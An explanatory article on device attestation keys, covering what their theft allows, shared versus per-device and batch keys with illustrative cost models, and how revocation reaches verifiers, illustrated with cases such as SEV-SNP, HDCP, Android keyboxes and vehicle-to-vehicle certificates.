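# Per-device keys, revocation and recovery after an attestation key is compromised

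## What is an attestation key, and what does its theft allow?

An attestation key is a secret key that a device uses to sign statements about its identity and the software it runs. Each signed statement is called an attestation, and the party that checks it and decides whether to believe it is called the verifier. Phones, login tokens, server processors and some AI chips carry such keys. A bank's server can refuse to deal with a machine that does not attest to a good state. A company that owns an AI model can withhold the decryption key until the receiving device has attested. Both uses come from *RFC 9334*, a general description of remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force approved for publication.

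Attestation depends on the key staying inside the device. A copy of the key produces the same signatures as the original, so anyone who extracts it can sign anything in the device's name.

### Signatures, challenges and certificates

A signature scheme uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message m, the device computes a hash h(m), a short value of fixed size that changes if any part of the message changes. It then computes a signature s = Sign(private key, h(m)). The verifier runs Verify(public key, h(m), s), which succeeds only if someone with the matching private key signed exactly that message, regardless of where the key was at the time.

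An attacker can also replay an old message that carries a genuine signature. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, give the example of an investor who sends a broker one buy or sell order a day over a network that an attacker controls. The attacker cannot forge an order but can store Monday's and deliver it again on Thursday. The usual remedy is a nonce, a random number used only once. The verifier sends a nonce as a challenge and the device includes it in what it signs, so the verifier knows that the answer was signed after the challenge was sent. A signed timestamp would also show that an answer is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many protected processors have no trustworthy clock.

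The verifier also needs to know that the public key it is using belongs to the device, since an impostor who passes off their own public key as the device's can sign in its name. It can check this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an authority, that a given public key belongs to a given subject. Costan and Devadas compare a certificate to an identity card, on which a government ties a name to a face. Authorities usually form a chain, in which a root authority signs certificates for intermediate authorities, and these sign everybody else's. The verifier needs a trustworthy copy of the root's public key and can check the rest by following the signatures down the chain. For attestation, the root is normally the manufacturer, which vouches that the private half of the chip's key exists only inside the chip.

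Certificates have expiry dates, which Costan and Devadas call the first line of defence when a private key leaks, because a certificate system has no obvious way to revoke a certificate.

### What the chip holds

AMD's server processors make a good example, because Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe their attestation from the silicon upwards. During manufacture AMD sets fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits that nobody can reset afterwards. They hold the chip's root secret, the value from which it derives other keys. A small separate controller on the same piece of silicon, the AMD Secure Processor, starts before the main cores do. It runs its own firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer supplies to start a chip and operate its internal parts. The attestation key comes out of a calculation of this form:

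attestation key = F(root secret, firmware versions)

Two chips with identical firmware have different keys because their root secrets differ, and a chip gets a new key when its firmware changes. F is a one-way function, so a thief who learns the key for one firmware version cannot feasibly work back to the root secret and compute the key for the next. If the thief learns the root secret itself, they can compute the chip's key for every version.

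The Secure Processor helps maintain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. In AMD's version, the protected unit is a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A cloud company may run many virtual machines on one server, using software called a hypervisor to divide the server among them. The hypervisor never holds the key that encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory.

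Every such promise depends on a trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the promise to hold. Here the TCB includes the processor, the Secure Processor's firmware and the customer's program. The customer also has to trust AMD to protect its signing keys. The hypervisor, the host's operating system, the memory chips and the network are outside the TCB.

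### One attestation of a server chip

Suppose a hospital rents a virtual machine and will send it patient records only if the machine is running the hospital's own software inside a TEE. The exchange, simplified from Asad and colleagues' account, goes as follows.

1. The hospital computes the measurement it expects, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents.
2. The cloud company loads the virtual machine. The Secure Processor updates a running hash for each page of memory: new hash = H(old hash, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions). One altered byte, or two pages in the wrong order, changes the final value.
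3. The hospital sends a nonce.
4. Software inside the virtual machine creates a fresh key pair for an encrypted connection. It gives the Secure Processor a hash that covers both the nonce and the new public key.
5. The Secure Processor assembles a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is on, and the hash from step 4. The Secure Processor signs the report with the attestation key.
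6. The hospital fetches three things from AMD: the certificate for that chip and firmware version, the certificates above it, and the current revocation list, a signed and dated list of certificates that nobody should trust any longer.
7. The hospital follows the chain from AMD's root key through a key for the product family to the chip's own key. It compares the root with a copy it already holds, and it looks for the chip's certificate on the revocation list.
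8. The hospital checks the signature on the report and then the contents. The measurement must match, debugging must be off, the firmware must be recent enough, and the hash must cover the right nonce and connection key.

If everything passes, the hospital sends the records over the connection whose key the report covered. The hospital has good evidence that a genuine AMD chip loaded exactly these bytes, but no evidence that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has broken into it since it started.

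### The same exchange with the key in a thief's hands

Suppose someone has copied the attestation key out of one such chip and can answer the hospital's messages. The thief may be using an ordinary computer with no protection. When the nonce arrives, the thief fills in a report with the measurement the hospital expects, debugging marked as off, the firmware version that belongs to the key, and the identifier of the chip the key came from. The last field holds a hash of the nonce and of a connection key the thief has just made. The thief signs the report with the stolen key and sends it.

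The hospital fetches the certificate, which is real. The chain leads to AMD's root, the signature is valid, and all the fields match. The hospital then sends the records over a well-encrypted connection to a machine where the thief can read them. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because it stops someone from replaying an old report and this one is new. Only the revocation list could have exposed the thief, and only if AMD had learned of the theft and listed the certificate, and the hospital had fetched the list since.

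Forgeries of this kind have happened. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several flaws to extract, through software alone, the secret from which first-generation SEV-SNP chips derive their attestation keys. The researchers could then forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. AMD patched the initial entry point. In November 2025 Intel told its customers that a program from an academic project called TEE.fail produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists, and a verifier using a list fetched after 9 November should reject the fakes. The sample checking tool that came with the program used an older stored list and kept accepting them.

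AMD's chips encrypt each virtual machine's memory with a separate random key, so a stolen attestation key does not by itself let an attacker read the memory of an honest machine that is already running. The harm comes from what verifiers do once they believe a false report, and it spreads further when more devices share the key. If all devices of a type share it, one successful attack defeats them all, which is called a class break.

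### The owner as attacker

The person holding a device may profit from extracting its attestation key. In most other uses of cryptography, the key's holder wants to keep it secret, as a bank does because it would be the first to suffer if its signing key leaked. Birkholz and colleagues write that in many cases a device's user or owner must be unable to extract its keys, and they name phones and login tokens as common examples.

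Such an attacker can keep the device on their own bench for as long as they like, with no guard or alarm to interrupt them, and can disconnect it from every network. If the first attempt destroys the chip, they can buy another, provided any chip of that type will do. Costan and Devadas classify physical attacks by cost. For the most demanding attacks, most of that cost is equipment, and it rises quickly as circuits shrink, which deters hobbyists more than governments.

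Makers of server chips have mostly not tried to stop an owner of this kind. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design treats the cloud company as hostile when it runs the hypervisor, but assumes it won't physically attack the chip. This is tolerable for cloud computing. A cloud company may load any software it likes, but Costan and Devadas observe that it earns money only if customers accept its attestations. That gives it a reason to cooperate that an owner without such customers lacks.

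### Why proposals for governing AI want these keys

Many proposals for governing AI would have chips report to an outside authority on their location, use, or licence to operate. In these proposals, the party under scrutiny holds the attestation key.

Several servers in known places would establish a chip's location by timing its replies to their messages, and the key would show that the right chip had replied. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names extraction of the key as the main security problem, since other chips could then impersonate that chip and give it a false location. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such a private key, and the paper says it is unclear how well NVIDIA has secured it. Because of this risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recognising each chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware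 instead of by a key.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that sign certificates of how they produced their results, so that an inspector could confirm a model's history. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the AI developer supplies the attestation and a regulator verifies it without seeing the model or its training data. According to that paper, the method still needs research before AI chips could support it to the standard regulation requires. Meanwhile, commercial pressure to keep track of chips is growing. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its monitoring tool.

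In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on each AI chip that would block the chip unless it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS also warns that commercial versions of these mechanisms do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

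### Two things that "revocation" can mean

People who talk of revoking a chip may mean that verifiers stop believing it, or that the chip itself stops working.

In the strict sense, revocation is a declaration that a key or certificate must no longer be trusted. Intel's response to TEE.fail was of this kind. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents a status field, included in the results of checking its chips' attestations, that shows whether a certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Revocation does not involve the chip itself, which computes as fast as before. Its owner loses only what verifiers granted because they trusted its attestations. For a cloud company that could be its whole business, but an owner who uses the chip in a private building and doesn't rely on any verifier may not notice.

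Stopping the chip requires a mechanism inside it, such as the expiring licence that CNAS proposes, a signed permission to operate that lapses unless the issuer renews it. Unlike in attestation, the issuer signs and the chip checks the signature. A stolen attestation key does not let anyone forge a licence, because the issuer's private key is not in the chip. The owner would have to defeat the check, which runs on hardware in their possession. But if the issuer renews licences based on what the chip reports about its location or use, the owner can more easily sign false reports with the stolen key and receive genuine licences.

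A revocation list takes effect only once verifiers have fetched the updated copy, which the chip's owner cannot prevent. An order to shut down has to reach the chip itself, so the owner can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip stops working unless the issuer renews the licence, but the chip then needs a measure of time or use that its owner cannot falsify.

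## Why does one shared key endanger every device, and what do per-device keys save?

When every device of a type holds the same attestation key, a single theft compromises them all, which makes it a class break. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, explains the idea with door locks. A burglar needs skill and time to pick a mechanical lock, and must start again on the next one even if it has the same design. An electronic hotel lock may have a flaw that lets an attacker make a card for every door. The attacker can also publish the method as software, which lets people with no skill open the doors too. Schneier compares this to the difference insurers see between burglaries, which happen to one house at a time, and floods, which hit everyone in town or no one. Unlike floods, though, attackers study the defences and look for class breaks.

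### What it costs to defeat n devices

Suppose an attacker spends R on research to work out how to extract a key from a certain type of chip, and then c on each extraction. R pays for specialists, equipment and the chips they ruin while learning. The cost of defeating n devices is then:

shared key: R

per-device keys: R + nc

With hypothetical values of R = $1 million, c = $5,000 and n = 100,000, compromising every device under a shared key costs the attacker about $1 million, or $10 per device. (This leaves out the single c spent extracting the key from one chip, which is too small to matter here.) Under per-device keys, it costs $501 million, or $5,010 per device. As n grows, the average cost approaches zero under a shared key but never falls below c under per-device keys.

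The protection from per-device keys therefore depends on how large c is. If the attack runs as software over a network, c might be $1, and breaking 100,000 devices would cost the attacker $11 each, even if every device had its own key. Per-device keys help most against attacks that require someone to work on each chip by hand.

Per-device keys also make revocation practical. If a thief steals one, the manufacturer can revoke it, and only that device can no longer attest. With a stolen shared key, the manufacturer must either cut off every honest owner or let the thief keep forging attestations.

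The formula R + nc applies to an attacker who wants the secrets inside 100,000 particular phones. But an attacker who wants verifiers to accept 100,000 unprotected machines as genuine needs only one key, because any number of machines can sign with copies of it. That costs R + c, or $10.05 per machine, which is almost as cheap as under a shared key. The cost rises only if verifiers detect the copies. If they reject a key once it appears on more than k machines, passing off m machines as genuine costs R + (m/k)c. With k = 100, the attacker needs 1,000 keys and pays $60 per machine, and with k = 1 the price returns to $5,010. A verifier can enforce this limit only if it can tell that two attestations came from the same key, which some privacy schemes deliberately prevent.

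### Device keys calculated from a master secret

Devices can have different keys and still depend on one secret. Many garage door remotes use a cipher called KeeLoq. Each remote has its own key, but a receiver has to be able to accept new remotes, so it stores a manufacturer key that helps it work out theirs. In 2008 a team of cryptographers extracted a manufacturer key from a commercial receiver, using on the order of 10,000 measurements. They could then clone a remote from a distance after overhearing at most two of its messages. A specialist needs to extract the key only once per manufacturer and can then pass it to people who couldn't have extracted it themselves. In the cost model, this lowers c to roughly the cost of overhearing those messages.

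HDCP, Intel's system for protecting high-definition video on the cable between a player and a screen, had a worse problem, because the device keys themselves gave away the master secret. An authority assigned each device A a public vector v(A), a row of 20 ones and 20 zeros in some order, and a private vector u(A) of 40 large numbers. Two devices exchange public vectors. Each multiplies the other's public vector by its own private one, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Both arrive at the same number, which they use as a shared secret:

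u(A) · v(B) = u(B) · v(A)

This works for any two licensed devices, even if they have never met, because the authority calculates every private vector from the same secret table S, which has 40 rows and 40 columns:

u(A) = S v(A)

The relation is linear, so it is easy to solve. If S were a single number, a device with public key 3 and private key 21 would reveal that S is 7. The real table has 1,600 unknown entries, and each device supplies 40 equations, so 40 suitable devices are enough. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) showed that a desktop computer could then recover the secret in a few seconds. A random set of 40 devices has about a 30% chance of being suitable, while a set of 50 almost always contains 40 that are. Devices give out their public vectors freely, so an attacker can check a set before extracting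 any private keys.

Defeating n devices then costs R + 40c, however large n is. With the illustrative figures above, that is $12 per device for 100,000 devices. In practice, an attacker might not have had to extract anything. Crosby and colleagues note that the HDCP licence let manufacturers buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 a pair.

HDCP had a revocation list, and players were supposed to refuse any device on it. Someone who knew S could evade the list by generating new key pairs that weren't on it. Crosby and colleagues considered having the authority sign each public vector, as in a certificate. Signatures would stop attackers from inventing new devices, but attackers could still calculate any existing device's private key and clone the device. The designers had chosen HDCP's scheme to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the basic elements of a circuit. Crosby and colleagues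 estimated that a secure version built from standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000.

In September 2010 someone posted the HDCP master key online. Two days after the first reports, Intel confirmed that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Intel was investigating how the key had got out, so the leak doesn't show that anyone had used the 40-device method. An Intel spokesperson quoted by TechSpot acknowledged that the key could generate valid device keys and pointed to legal remedies against anyone who built a device to exploit it. A year later, researchers at Ruhr University in Germany defeated HDCP with about $200 of equipment, according to The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011).

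### Shared keys that only wrap the device keys

Intel's chipsets, which connect a processor to the rest of the computer, also combine unique keys with a shared one, but in a safer way. A chipset contains a small controller with its own root secret, called the chipset key. Intel (2020) explains that each chip has its own random chipset key, although news reports that year gave some readers the impression that a whole generation of chipsets shared one. Chips in the same family do share a hardware key, which Intel uses to encrypt, or wrap, each chipset key before storing it in the fuses. Someone who reads the fuses gets only the encrypted version.

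The reports came after the security company Positive Technologies found an error in the controller's built-in startup code, which firmware updates can't correct. According to the company's *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, most chipsets that Intel had released in the previous five years had the error, and an attacker who extracted a chipset key could pass off another computer as the victim's. SecurityWeek reported that the company had so far recovered only an encrypted chipset key, and that its researcher Mark Ermolov expected someone to obtain the hardware key by mid-2020. *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020) quotes the company's prediction of "utter chaos" once that happened.

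Under the cost model, the danger seems narrower. A wrapping key doesn't generate device keys, so a thief who has it must still read the encrypted key out of each chip. The theft would remove one layer of protection from the whole family, but the attacker would still have to spend c on every device. In HDCP, by contrast, an attacker with the master secret could compute the private key of a device they had never touched. Stealing the wrapping key would still greatly help an attacker who only needs to forge attestations, since one chip is enough for that.

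Ermolov reported a similar finding in August 2024 about Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's TEE for protecting individual programs. He had read two root keys out of an Intel processor, including the one its attestation depends on. According to heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel replied that the chip was a cheap Celeron it had discontinued years before, that Ermolov had physical access to it, and that he used flaws for which Intel had offered patches since 2017. Each processor also has different root keys.

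These keys, too, were still encrypted. In *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Lauverjat explains that Ermolov did not obtain the global wrapping key needed to decrypt them, and that Ermolov and Intel agree on this. The wrapping key is built into the processor's circuitry and is the same in every chip made from the same mask, the template used to print the circuit. Lauverjat works for Mithril Security, which has sold software built on SGX and so has an interest in reassuring customers, but he does point out that nobody can replace keys held in fuses, so anyone who has copied the encrypted keys could use them if the wrapping key ever leaked. He thinks that reading the wrapping key from the circuitry would be far harder than reading fuses, and that it is more likely to leak through a software flaw. In that case, he expects Intel to revoke the affected processors.

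### One secret given to every machine that attests

Even if every device key is unique and nothing links them, the system that relies on them may give every device the same secret. The Secret Network did this. It is a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, and it runs programs inside SGX to keep users' balances and transactions private. Before a new computer could join, the existing ones checked its attestation. If it passed, they sent it the consensus seed, a 32-byte value, in encrypted form. All the network's decryption keys came from this seed, and every member computer had a copy.

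van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, joined with a single server. Computers that propose new entries to the record had to put down a deposit of about $35,000, but an ordinary member only had to pass attestation. The server's processor had a flaw that researchers had made public in August 2022, and Intel's attestation service was still reporting such machines as trusted. From this one server the team extracted the seed, which could decrypt the contents of every program on the network and reveal users' balances and past transfers. They tested it only on their own transactions. The network's currency was worth about $150 million at the time.

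In the cost model, this attack costs R + c no matter how many computers are in the network. R was low because other researchers had already published the flaw. Unique attestation keys made no difference because the attacker wanted what the network gave to any machine that attested successfully.

The network's operators blocked vulnerable machines from joining and moved to a new seed. That protected later transactions but couldn't restore the privacy of earlier ones, because the old seed had been in use since the network's launch, the old encrypted records were public, and nobody could be sure who else had extracted the seed. Van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to use several separate encryption keys instead of one master key, so that a single extraction exposes less.

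### Batch keys on phones and login tokens

A unique key also identifies the device. If a phone used the same unique key to answer every app, the companies behind the apps could compare records and recognise the phone. To avoid this, manufacturers have given the same attestation key to a large batch of devices, so that a signature shows only which batch a device belongs to. Login tokens that follow the standards of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, have used batch keys for this reason.

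Android's rules once suggested that a manufacturer could comply by using one key for a product until it had made at least 100,000 units, and a different key for each 100,000 if it made more. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024), the rules no longer require devices to share keys and now require only that nobody can use the keys as permanent identifiers.

With b devices in a batch, defeating n devices costs R + (n/b)c. Using the same illustrative figures, an attacker targeting a million phones in batches of 100,000 must extract ten keys and pays about $1.05 per phone. Revoking a key cuts off up to 100,000 phones instead of one.

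People have obtained Android attestation keys without attacking a chip. A manufacturer delivers the key and its certificates to a phone in a file called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how these files leak. Normally the manufacturer encrypts the file for one particular phone, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But development tools also accept unencrypted files, and some manufacturers or suppliers have used them on phones they sold. Google forbids this but can't practically check for it automatically, and relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

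The main buyers of leaked keyboxes are people who have modified their own phones and want verifiers to accept them as unmodified. According to A-SIT Plus, buyers often get poor value. Community reports suggest that a traded key commonly stops working within days or a couple of weeks, and many sellers offer keys that Google has already revoked. Criminals who want to spread malware widely have little use for leaked keys, since they would need a constant supply of fresh ones and can defraud people more cheaply by phishing.

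Revoking a batch key also affects the honest owners in that batch. Their phones begin to fail checks, and they can't fix the problem without the manufacturer's help, as XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out. This makes it harder to revoke a key quickly. Batch keys had been compulsory since Android 8.0 when Google (2019) wrote that it had to revoke compromised keys immediately. Under the current policy in Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but it usually waits if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it takes the scale of the impact into account. A thief with the key of a large batch may therefore have longer to use it.

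### Google's replacement for batch keys

Google's solution, remote key provisioning, gives each phone a unique key that apps never see (Bires, 2022, *Upgrading Android Attestation*).

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair inside its secure hardware. The factory reads out only the public key and sends it to Google.
2. Once the owner connects the phone to the internet, it generates further key pairs for attestation. It asks Google to certify them and signs the request with its permanent private key.
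3. Google checks the signature against the public key from the factory and returns certificates, which generally last no more than two months.
4. The phone uses a different attestation key for each app, and repeats the process when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

The apps can't link their records because they see different keys. Google divides the work among its servers so that the one that identifies the phone doesn't see the attestation keys being certified. The factory never handles a private key, so it can't leak one.

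An attacker could still extract the permanent key from a phone's hardware and request certificates in that phone's name. The damage would be easier to contain than with a batch key, because Google could refuse further requests from that one phone and any certificates already issued would soon expire. Google can also withhold certificates from phones whose software has a known flaw and resume once the owner updates it. Bires gives this kind of recovery and preventing leaks from factories as the two main reasons for the change.

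The move to remote provisioning has taken longer than Google planned. Google introduced it as an option in Android 12, and Bires expected it to become compulsory in Android 13. According to Google's current documentation, support was still optional under the Android 15 policy, and only phones that launch with Android 16 must rely on it exclusively. In February 2026 Google began issuing certificates under a new root key. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that phones with remote provisioning have used only the new root since 10 April 2026.

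Older phones that received their keys in the factory can't switch to the new root. Verifiers have to trust both roots for as long as they want to accept those phones, and need to check the revocation list for leaked keys. A-SIT Plus suggests that services with stricter requirements could require remote provisioning, which would shut out owners of older phones whose keys have never leaked.

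## How does news of a revocation reach verifiers and devices that are often offline?

A verifier keeps accepting a revoked key until it receives notice of the revocation. How long this lasts depends on how the notice is delivered and on what the verifier does when it can't get updates.

### What a revocation list contains

The standard form of a revocation list is the certificate revocation list (CRL). In the format that Intel (2020) specifies for its SGX processors, a CRL contains:

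- the issuer, meaning the authority that signed the certificates
- the date of issue
- the date of the next update
- the list's own number, which goes up with each new list
- an identifier for the issuer's public key
- the revoked certificates, each identified by its serial number
- the issuer's signature

Intel publishes three of these lists. One covers the intermediate authorities, one covers processors in machines with a single processor package, and one covers processors in machines with several. Each processor's certificate includes the address of the list that applies to it. These certificates last about seven years, so without a list a thief could use a stolen key for most of the processor's working life.

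The verifier checks the signature on the revocation list, confirms that the list's next update isn't overdue, and looks for the serial number. It can accept the list from anyone, even the device it is checking, because nobody can remove an entry without invalidating the signature. The signature on an old list is still valid, so the verifier needs the date check as well.

Authorities typically issue revocation lists daily or monthly, according to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), and a verifier can store a copy for use offline. List size can be a problem, as *V'CER* (2022) puts the list for the median web certificate at 51 KB and the largest at 76 MB. To save bandwidth, an authority can publish delta lists, which contain only the changes since a full list the verifier already has.

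### Asking about one certificate

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier queries the authority's server about a single certificate and gets a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer can be more recent than a monthly list, but the verifier has to be online, and the authority learns which certificate the verifier is checking. On the web, that reveals which site someone is visiting.

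Stapling avoids both problems. The website or device fetches the signed answer about its own certificate and presents it with the certificate, so the verifier needs no connection. However, a thief who obtained a "good" answer just before the revocation can present it until it expires.

### The exposure window

The time during which a verifier may accept a stolen key is, at worst:

exposure window = detection time + publication delay + cache lifetime

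Suppose a thief extracts a key on 1 March. The manufacturer finds out ten days later, spends two days checking, and publishes a new revocation list on 13 March. A verifier that keeps each list for 30 days downloaded the old one just before the new one came out, so it won't fetch another until 12 April. The thief can use the key with that verifier for 10 + 2 + 30 = 42 days. If verifiers fetch their lists at random times, the average is 27 days.

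A verifier that fetches a list every day reduces the worst case to 13 days. Fetching every hour would save less than one more day, since most of the 13 days is spent detecting the theft. If nobody notices the theft, the window lasts until the certificate expires.

### Failing open or closed

A verifier that can't get fresh revocation information can either accept the certificate anyway (failing open) or reject it (failing closed). If it fails open, an attacker who controls the network can present the stolen key and block the check. Failing closed locks out every honest device when the authority's server breaks down, which an attacker can cause on purpose.

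Web browsers mostly failed open. The authorities' OCSP servers had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable, as heise online's *Schedule published* recalls, and a browser that failed closed would have blocked working websites whenever one went down. An option called Must-Staple let a website's certificate instruct browsers to refuse a connection without a stapled answer. Helme, in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025*, explains that site owners were reluctant to make their availability depend on a server they didn't control. Must-Staple also never gained wide browser support, according to ISRG's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*. (ISRG, the Internet Security Research Group, is the nonprofit that runs the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.)

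For a hospital deciding whether to send patient records to a server, wrongly accepting an attestation does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because the hospital can't get the records back, whereas a wrong rejection only delays them. A verifier that always checks a revocation list can still be fooled if the list is out of date, as happened with the checking tool in the TEE.fail case.

### The web's move to compressed lists and short-lived certificates

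Let's Encrypt switched off OCSP on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in CRLs. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. The service also took a lot of resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

By then, Firefox could carry a list of every revocation. The roughly 3,000 active CRLs for the web total 300 MB, too much for each browser to download daily. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed version that averages 300 kB a day, with a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small delta updates in between. Firefox updates it every 12 hours. Chrome's list is about 600 kB but covers only about 1% of revocations. Mozilla argues that a browser needs all of them, because about half have no stated reason and nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

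The compression relies on filters, which are compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set, though they sometimes give false positives. Public logs list the certificates that web authorities issue, so Mozilla can work out in advance which unrevoked certificates the first filter would wrongly flag and add a second filter to correct those errors. A chip manufacturer knows which certificates it has issued, so it could do the same.

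Short-lived certificates remove the need for a revocation list, since the authority can stop renewing them if a key leaks. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just under seven days, available to all its users. Industry rules don't require certificates this short-lived to carry any revocation information (webhosting.today, *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13*, 2026). In the March example, the worst case would be 10 + 2 + 6.7 = 18.7 days, even for verifiers that never download anything.

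Most websites still use longer-lived certificates. The 160-hour certificates are optional, and the default is still 90 days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, acknowledges that not every site has automated its renewals. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days from March 2029.

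### When only one side is offline

If the verifier is offline and the device is online, the device can bring a stapled answer or a recently issued certificate, which the verifier can check with only the authority's public key and a reliable clock. Otherwise, the verifier has to use its stored list, which may not include recent revocations.

If the device is offline and the verifier is online, revocation works well, because the verifier can fetch the current list. But honest owners' devices can't collect new keys or certificates while offline. A sensor that connects once a month can't use six-day certificates, because verifiers would reject it most of the time even if its key had never been stolen. Expiring chip licences would have a similar effect on chips that honest owners keep offline.

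Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested an attestation system in *AMORT-V1* in which a central computer shares a different temporary key with each industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery in factories and power plants. They revoked one identity in each of three groups, of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and all the others continued to attest. The central computer took about 35 microseconds to replace each key, or 351 milliseconds for 10,000. When a controller reconnected after an hour offline, the central computer could process its stored reports, one for each second, in less than 9 milliseconds.

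These figures suggest that computing time is no obstacle to giving every device its own key. They don't include the work of reaching 10,000 machines, since the test had only five physical controllers. They probably also leave out the key exchange, because Das and colleagues measured 63 microseconds for the central computer's part in one exchange. A thief who has a controller's permanent key could use it to obtain the next temporary key, so replacing the temporary key doesn't shut them out. The study doesn't consider attacks that physically extract keys.

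### When two offline devices check each other

Suppose device A has to verify device B while both are offline. A's revocation list dates from March, and the manufacturer revoked B in April, so A cannot detect the revocation. A nonce would show that B's answer is new, but not that B's certificate is still good. A can only limit how old its information may be, by rejecting every device once its own list is overdue for an update.

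This requires trusted time, meaning a clock that an attacker can't change. If someone sets A's clock back to March, the old list looks current and expired certificates look valid. A TEE with no such clock may take the time from the surrounding machine, which the attacker could control.

A must also reject replays of old lists from before B's revocation. It can store the highest list number it has seen and refuse any list with a lower one. But if an attacker can restore A's storage from an earlier copy, the higher number is lost. To prevent this, A needs a hardware counter that only goes up.

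Das and colleagues tested this kind of protection on the sequence numbers of attestation reports. In 150 trials, they restarted controllers from old stored data. Without a hardware counter, the controllers reused 19,200 numbers. With a counter in a separate security chip, they detected the old data every time, and restarting took about 10 milliseconds. A counter would stop A from going back to an older list, but A would still need the current time to tell that a newer one exists.

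### Cars that change their names

Cars that exchange safety messages face this problem constantly. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the leading American design for these vehicle-to-everything (V2X) messages. Each car broadcasts signed messages giving its position and speed up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. The receiving car has to decide quickly whether to trust a message from an unknown car, often without a connection to any authority.

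To make cars hard to track, the system gives each one a one- to three-year supply of certificates under different pseudonyms, with at least 20 for each week. A three-year supply is 3,120 certificates, so listing them all for 10,000 revoked cars would take about 250 MB at 8 bytes per entry.

The design instead revokes all of a car's future pseudonyms with one entry. In simplified form:

1. An authority picks a random secret seed for the car and derives a new one each week by hashing the last: s(i) = H(s(i − 1)).
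2. For certificate j in week i, it encrypts j using that week's seed as the key: p(i, j) = E(s(i), j).
3. A second authority does the same with its own seeds. The certificate issuer combines the two results into a linkage value, v(i, j) = p₁(i, j) XOR p₂(i, j), and puts it in the certificate.
4. To revoke the car from week i onwards, the system publishes the two seeds for that week. Other cars can then calculate all its linkage values for that week and every later one, and reject messages that carry them.

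Nobody can reverse the hash, so the published seeds don't reveal the car's earlier journeys. Because there are two authorities, neither can track a car alone. A list of 10,000 revoked cars is about 400 KB, but each receiving car must calculate at least 200,000 linkage values a week to use it.

Brecht and colleagues suggest that cars pass the revocation list to each other as they drive by, and cite a simulation in which one roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours. The list's signature prevents a car from altering it, but a car can still withhold it. Khodaei and Papadimitratos wrote in *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) that there was no consensus on how to distribute these lists. The problem remained in August 2026, when *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) pointed out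 that a car can meet a compromised one and drive out of range before news of the revocation arrives.

*SALT-V* (2025) proposes that roadside units broadcast the time and a compressed revocation list together in one signed message, typically once a second. The list is a Bloom filter, a common type of filter, whose size in bits is:

m = −n ln p / (ln 2)²

For 10,000 revocations and a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging a good certificate, the revocation filter takes about 18 kB. Cars near a roadside unit get a recent revocation list and a trustworthy time from the same message, but cars on a road without a unit get neither.

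### Making the revoked car stop itself

European standards let pseudonyms expire instead of listing them as revoked, so a car can stay active for weeks after the authority has identified it as malicious. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method that doesn't need a trusted clock in the car. It relies on a protected component that holds the car's keys and signs its messages.

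The authority regularly broadcasts a signed message called a heartbeat, containing the time and a short list of newly revoked pseudonyms. The component sets its clock from the heartbeats and stops signing if it finds one of its own pseudonyms on the list. An attacker who controls the rest of the car can withhold the heartbeats, but then the component's clock stops, and other cars reject its messages once their timestamps are more than T seconds old.

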